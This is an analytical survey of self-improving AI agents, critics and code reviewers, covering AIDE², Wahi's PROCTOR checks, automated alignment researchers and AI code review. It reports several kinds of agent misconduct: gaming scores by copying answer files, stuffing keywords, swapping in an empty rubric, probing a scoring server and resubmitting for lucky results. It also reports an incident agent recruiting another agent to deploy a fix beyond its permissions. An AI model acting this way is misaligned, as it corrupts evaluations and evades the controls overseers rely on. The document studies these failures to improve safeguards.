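In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure that diagnoses failures stays fixed. HyperAgents, the system to which Xie and colleagues added a forecaster, is a single program that can rewrite any part of itself, including that procedure (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperagents*). It added its own tools for improvement, including a memory that persists between rounds and a record of past performance.

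In the main experiments, agents couldn't change the evaluation procedure or the rule for choosing which agent to edit next. Only a preliminary experiment included changes to the selection rule.

Gains on paper review and on designing rewards for robots carried over to held-out tasks. The researchers then moved agents that had evolved in these two areas to grading mathematics, where the agents were still good at producing better task-solving code. Nearly all of that benefit came from the transferred code for proposing edits, which is evidence that the system had become better at improving itself. The researchers say this doesn't yet show that improvement accelerates.

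On coding, the experiments by Xie and colleagues provide an independent check, because ordinary HyperAgents, without the forecaster, also improved on held-out tasks there.

### AIDE² and its hidden score

Weco, which makes the machine-learning research agent AIDE, introduced AIDE² in 2026. In AIDE², an outer loop rewrites the research agent and, according to the conference site AI Engineer, selects improvements under fixed evaluation budgets. The Innermost Loop newsletter *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) reports that the loop ran unattended for eight days and went through seven versions of the agent, and that the result beat two years of manual tuning.

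The outer loop graded versions on a metric hidden from the inner agent, which therefore couldn't game it. The rate of reward hacking fell from 63% to 34%, which The Innermost Loop attributes to the hidden metric. This fits the Atari experiments by Guo and colleagues, where agents did better when they couldn't see the audit scores. But 34% is still high for an agent whose job is to report research results.

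AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) reports that the experiment ran for about 100 outer steps and that the agents beat the hand-tuned version on held-out benchmarks. The benchmark result matters more than the number of improved versions, because luck alone would produce about four "improvements" in 100 steps if all the versions were equally good and the loop kept each new record score. As of July 2026, Weco had not released the code or data needed to repeat the experiment.

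Huxiu's survey article *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) also reports gains on unseen tasks, but notes that nobody had shown the later versions to be better at improving another agent. A research agent can get better at its ordinary work without getting better at rewriting itself.

### Survivors and missing forecasts

Even an analysis of complete logs can be misleading if it counts only the agents that survived. One of the preset goals in the Darwin Gödel Machine was to keep the agent from exceeding its context limit, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Six of the agents produced with this goal survived, meaning they worked well enough to attempt at least 50 tasks, and all six hit the limit less often than their parents. Only about a third of the agents that survived other edits did so.

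The system tried this goal 34 times, and 18% of those attempts led to a working agent that hit the limit less often, compared with 13% of attempts without the goal. Adjusting for which agents were eligible for the goal reduced the difference to 3 points, which could easily be chance. A critic trained only on archived agents would learn that edits with this goal nearly always succeed.

The logs also can't show whether o1 was calibrated, because its instructions didn't require a probability. It had to summarize the log, list possible improvements and write a detailed plan for one "high-impact" improvement, so all its proposals implied the same confidence. Most self-improving systems don't record probabilities either. Asking the model how likely the new agent is to work, and how likely it is to beat its parent, would take almost no extra work. A run of 80 rounds would then produce 80 forecasts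 with known outcomes, enough to detect severe overconfidence but too few to correct it precisely.

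## Field reports from companies and laboratories

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors ran on public benchmarks that came with working tests. Companies run similar loops on contracts, model training and their own code, and often have to build the tests, answer keys and scoring software themselves. These can fail even when the grading model works as intended.

Wahi's account of prompt-rewriting loops covers ten sets of test cases, nine on legal and commercial documents and one on code quality. It sorts eleven failures into four classes, depending on whether the error came from the critic's judgment, the answer key, an optimizer or agent gaming the score, or the scoring software.

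The critic gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a backend service that never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. It praised the service's conventional naming, while a human expert gave the service 1. In another case, the critic identified code that silently discarded every error but described it as defensive. Telling the critic to read more carefully probably wouldn't have helped, because it had already identified the problem and misjudged it.

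An error in the answer key did more lasting damage. The software that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked a clause as compliant whenever the record lacked a particular string. It therefore approved an agreement that was missing required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission and lost points for it, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

Some agents gamed the score by reading the expected answers in files left over from earlier test runs. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to files. In another loop, the optimizer found that the critic tended to pass explanations containing certain legal terms, and it instructed the agent to use those terms in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

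The team discovered the copied answers partly by luck. One of the 47 cases was faulty and required the agent to flag a full stop as a serious violation. No agent would do that without copying the answer, so the perfect scores revealed the cheating. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases.

### How an empty rubric beat a real one

The most striking failure of the scoring software came from the code-quality loop, which tuned a critic to rate software directories from 1 to 5 and match a set of reference ratings. The critic's ratings were off by 0.96 points on average.

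The optimizer then replaced the critic's rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the critic returned prose with no ratings, and the scoring software silently filled in a 3 for every missing rating. The average error fell to 0.92 because 3 was closer to the typical reference rating than the critic's usual 4s and 5s. The loop promoted the placeholder, and only a human audit caught the problem.

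A critic that always answers 3 is useless for ranking, like the earlier critic that gave every change a 20% chance. Checking whether the critic ranked the directories correctly would have exposed the problem, and so would treating a missing rating as a failure.

Later attempts to improve the critic by rewriting its rubric failed. Over four rounds, exact agreement with the reference ratings fell from 46.3% (25 of 54) to 42.6% (23 of 54). Wahi then had the critic write its reasons before its rating instead of after, and agreement rose to 51.9% (28 of 54). That is only three more matches than with the original rubric, so luck could explain much of the gain.

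The same prompt had looked far better during tuning, when it matched 80% of the ratings on 15 directories. Those 15 are part of the 54, so the percentages imply the following:

| Directories | Who supplied the reference ratings | Exact matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 used for tuning | Senior engineers | 12 (80%) |
| 39 others | A model tuned to match the engineers | 16 (41%) |
| All 54 | Both | 28 (52%) |

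Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. The change of raters may also have contributed, since the tuned model's ratings differed from the engineers' by up to 0.3 points on average.

### Checks that the critic can't overrule

Wahi's remedy is a system called PROCTOR, in which no component both proposes a change and applies it. One model diagnoses failures but is not allowed to write prompt text. Another drafts an edit, and a third, called the Teacher, grades the draft. None of the three has tools. An orchestrator runs the tests and applies the edits.

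Let *S* be the current prompt and *p* a proposed edit. *M*(*p*) is 1 if the edit passes a set of mechanical rules, *T*(*p*) is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and *R* is the measured pass rate. The orchestrator applies the edit only if

*M*(*p*) = 1 and *T*(*p*) = 1,

and keeps it only if

*R*(*S* with *p*) ≥ *R*(*S*).

The mechanical rules limit how many examples and instructions an edit can change. They also forbid adding instructions to read files or run commands, and require that the scoring software can still read the output. The Teacher can reject an edit that passes these rules, but it can't approve one that breaks them. These checks use very little compute. In one run, diagnosing, drafting and grading took about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests took about 45 million.

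Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals over roughly fifty rounds. In six of them, the Teacher had approved an edit that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%, which is good evidence against letting the Teacher decide alone. The total of 13 is less useful as a measure of what the automatic checks catch, because it includes the deleted rubric, which had already been promoted when a person noticed it.

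The final test is also weak on small sets of cases. It keeps any edit that leaves the pass rate unchanged, and most of the sets have fewer than 20 cases, so an edit that harmed 3% of real contracts would probably go unnoticed. The best evidence of real improvement comes from a set of 100 cases, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out ones. Wahi thinks gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain is only two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged prompt can change the result by one case.

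Wahi acknowledges several remaining problems. The Teacher is still a language model reading text written to persuade it. After a rejection, the drafting model retains the Teacher's objections and can try up to three times, so it may learn to get the Teacher's approval instead of improving the prompt. The scan for forbidden instructions catches only the phrasings on its list. An edit that deleted the tax rules could pass the mechanical checks and raise the score, because the score would still depend on the wrong label.

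Separating the roles works only if the components can't cooperate to get around the separation. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes an agent that investigated incidents at Anthropic but had no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent on Slack to push a fix. A human reviewer stopped the change, and Clinton concluded that an agent's access to other agents must count as part of its permissions.

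### Researchers that answer to a remote score

A research agent can also propose changes and leave the verdict to an outside measurement. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem in AI safety, which was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score was

(result with the weak model's labels − weak model's own result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's own result).

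If the weak model gets 60% right and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets it to 75% scores 0.75.

The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. They had no access to the correct labels, so they sent predictions to a remote server, which returned a score. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of combined agent time and cost about $18,000.

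The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the optimizer's curse makes the score of 0.97 optimistic. Results on other data are a better guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method from the chat dataset scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

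The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78 on the chat data, so the best method may still be untested at that scale.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some exploited accidental patterns in the datasets, some kept lucky random seeds, and some extracted information about the answers from the scoring server. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours.

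The researchers disqualified the entries they caught using exploits, but ordinary held-out data didn't reveal every exploit. In mathematics and coding, the harder problems they had set aside contained the same accidental patterns, so methods that relied on those patterns still scored well. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets, and Anthropic adds that people should inspect the methods as well as the results.

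The remote score mattered because neither Claude nor the researchers could reliably predict which ideas would work. In early trials, progress was much slower when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, partly because many of them sounded principled but did not work. The agents also succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

### Several measurements for each change

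In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made the outside measurement harder to game. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviours included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

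For each behaviour, a separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method had closed, then took the geometric mean of the results. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gets 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57%. A method that brings no improvement on one benchmark gets zero overall. The program also rejected methods that clearly lowered general ability, and it ran a further benchmark that the agents never saw.

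The top-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no effect, this would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the behaviour they targeted in an automated audit that simulates adversarial conversations.

The size of the gains is less certain. In an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. These figures are inflated because each is the best of many attempts, typically around 150. The revised title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

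Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because when the agents optimized only one, the improvement didn't generalize. Good methods were probably also identified largely by their benchmark scores, since Baig and colleagues found that even leading models were close to chance at judging safety proposals by reading them. But some of the benchmarks used a language model to grade answers, so the measurements still partly depended on model judgment.

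Self-criticism was still used to enforce the rules. Another instance of Opus 4.8 read each method's code before training and blocked any that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. After the runs, Opus 4.8 reviewed suspicious logs and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which deliberately exploits the optimizer's curse. The true number of cheating cases could be higher, because the same model wrote the methods, approved the code and confirmed the cheating.

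In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap on the automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This evidence is weaker because Sonnet 5 was optimizing its score on that same audit, and 65% was the best of more than 50 attempts.

An outside score doesn't guarantee success. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built other agents, with feedback on development tasks and a final test on hidden ones. The results varied widely between runs and rarely matched human-designed systems.

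### Models that review code written by models

Code review is probably where models most often check their own kind of work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. A model reads each proposed change, called a pull request, and comments on any bugs it finds.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer that OpenAI uses. The reviewer has the same underlying model as Codex, the coding agent whose work it often checks. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people.

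These percentages measure how often people acted on comments, not how often the comments were right, since an author may accept a bad suggestion or ignore a good one. The 36% is also ambiguous, because a reviewer may make few comments either when the code is good or when the reviewer misses the same problems as the author.

The developers chose to favour precision, meaning few false alarms, over recall, meaning few missed bugs. Let *p* be the probability that a finding is correct, *S* the saving if it is, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the further cost of a false alarm. Their formula says that a comment is worth making when

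*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0, that is, when *p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A bug that would waste an hour is worth mentioning if its probability is above 21%, but a minor flaw that would waste six minutes is worth mentioning only above 94%. These thresholds, like the earlier one for accepting changes, work only if the reviewer's probabilities are calibrated.

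A reviewer tuned this way would be a poor acceptance rule, because it leaves many possible bugs unreported and the system would treat the lack of a report as approval. Trębacz and colleagues make a similar distinction. The automated checks they use during training are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that causes more false alarms.

The recall test used bugs that an earlier OpenAI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a smaller share of these bugs in code written by Codex than in code written by people, and the share fell faster on Codex's code when the reviewer had less computing power. This is consistent with the reviewer and Codex sharing blind spots, though bugs in Codex's code may just be subtler. The test can't include bugs that both the earlier reviewer and the people checking it missed, so true recall is probably lower.

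Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but they may not have marked every wrong finding. The share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't measure how many bugs remained. In a retrospective test, Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past incidents on Anthropic's website. Those bugs had already escaped the usual checks, so they were probably harder to catch than average. The test is also weak evidence about self-review, because engineers had written the code.

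The reviewer's access to information can matter as much as its independence. Anthropic reports that a bug in Claude Code passed human reviews, automated reviews and tests. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. Clinton says that Anthropic uses several narrowly focused reviewers because they don't share biases and blind spots. That claim seems too strong if the reviewers run on the same model. Different instructions may make their errors less alike, as they did when Song and colleagues varied the grading prompt. Separate contexts should also reduce self-attribution bias.

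Some published measures can give a reviewer a good score for making no suggestions. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) defines precision as the share of its reviewer's suggestions that developers adopted, and gives pull requests with no suggestions a perfect score. It defines recall as the reviewer's share of all adopted suggestions, so a bug that nobody noticed doesn't affect either number.

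AI code review looks less useful when it is judged by running tests on the final code. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third responded to the comments. The reviewer found legitimate problems, but the average score on SWE-bench Pro didn't change significantly.

### Why these reports can't give a failure rate

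Most experiments on self-critics use scoring software that the researchers have already checked. In Wahi's loops and at Anthropic, the failures came from parts that such experiments rarely vary, including a default value, a label converter and a chat channel between agents. Developers can use these failures to decide what to check, even without knowing how common they are.

These reports can't establish how common such problems are because they mostly cover the ones somebody noticed. Wahi recorded failures that came up during other work, and might have missed the copied answers without the faulty test case. Companies also choose which figures to publish, and Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenHands offer customers the reviewers they describe. The systems, tasks and definitions of success differ too much to combine the numbers.

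To estimate its false acceptance rate, a company would have to pick accepted changes at random, investigate each one thoroughly and count how many didn't help. If 6 out of 200 didn't, the estimate would be 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 6%. Clinton reports that people at Anthropic already review a sample of the changes that automated reviewers approve. The sample favours riskier changes, but Anthropic could adjust for that and estimate the rate. Clinton gives no results from these reviews.
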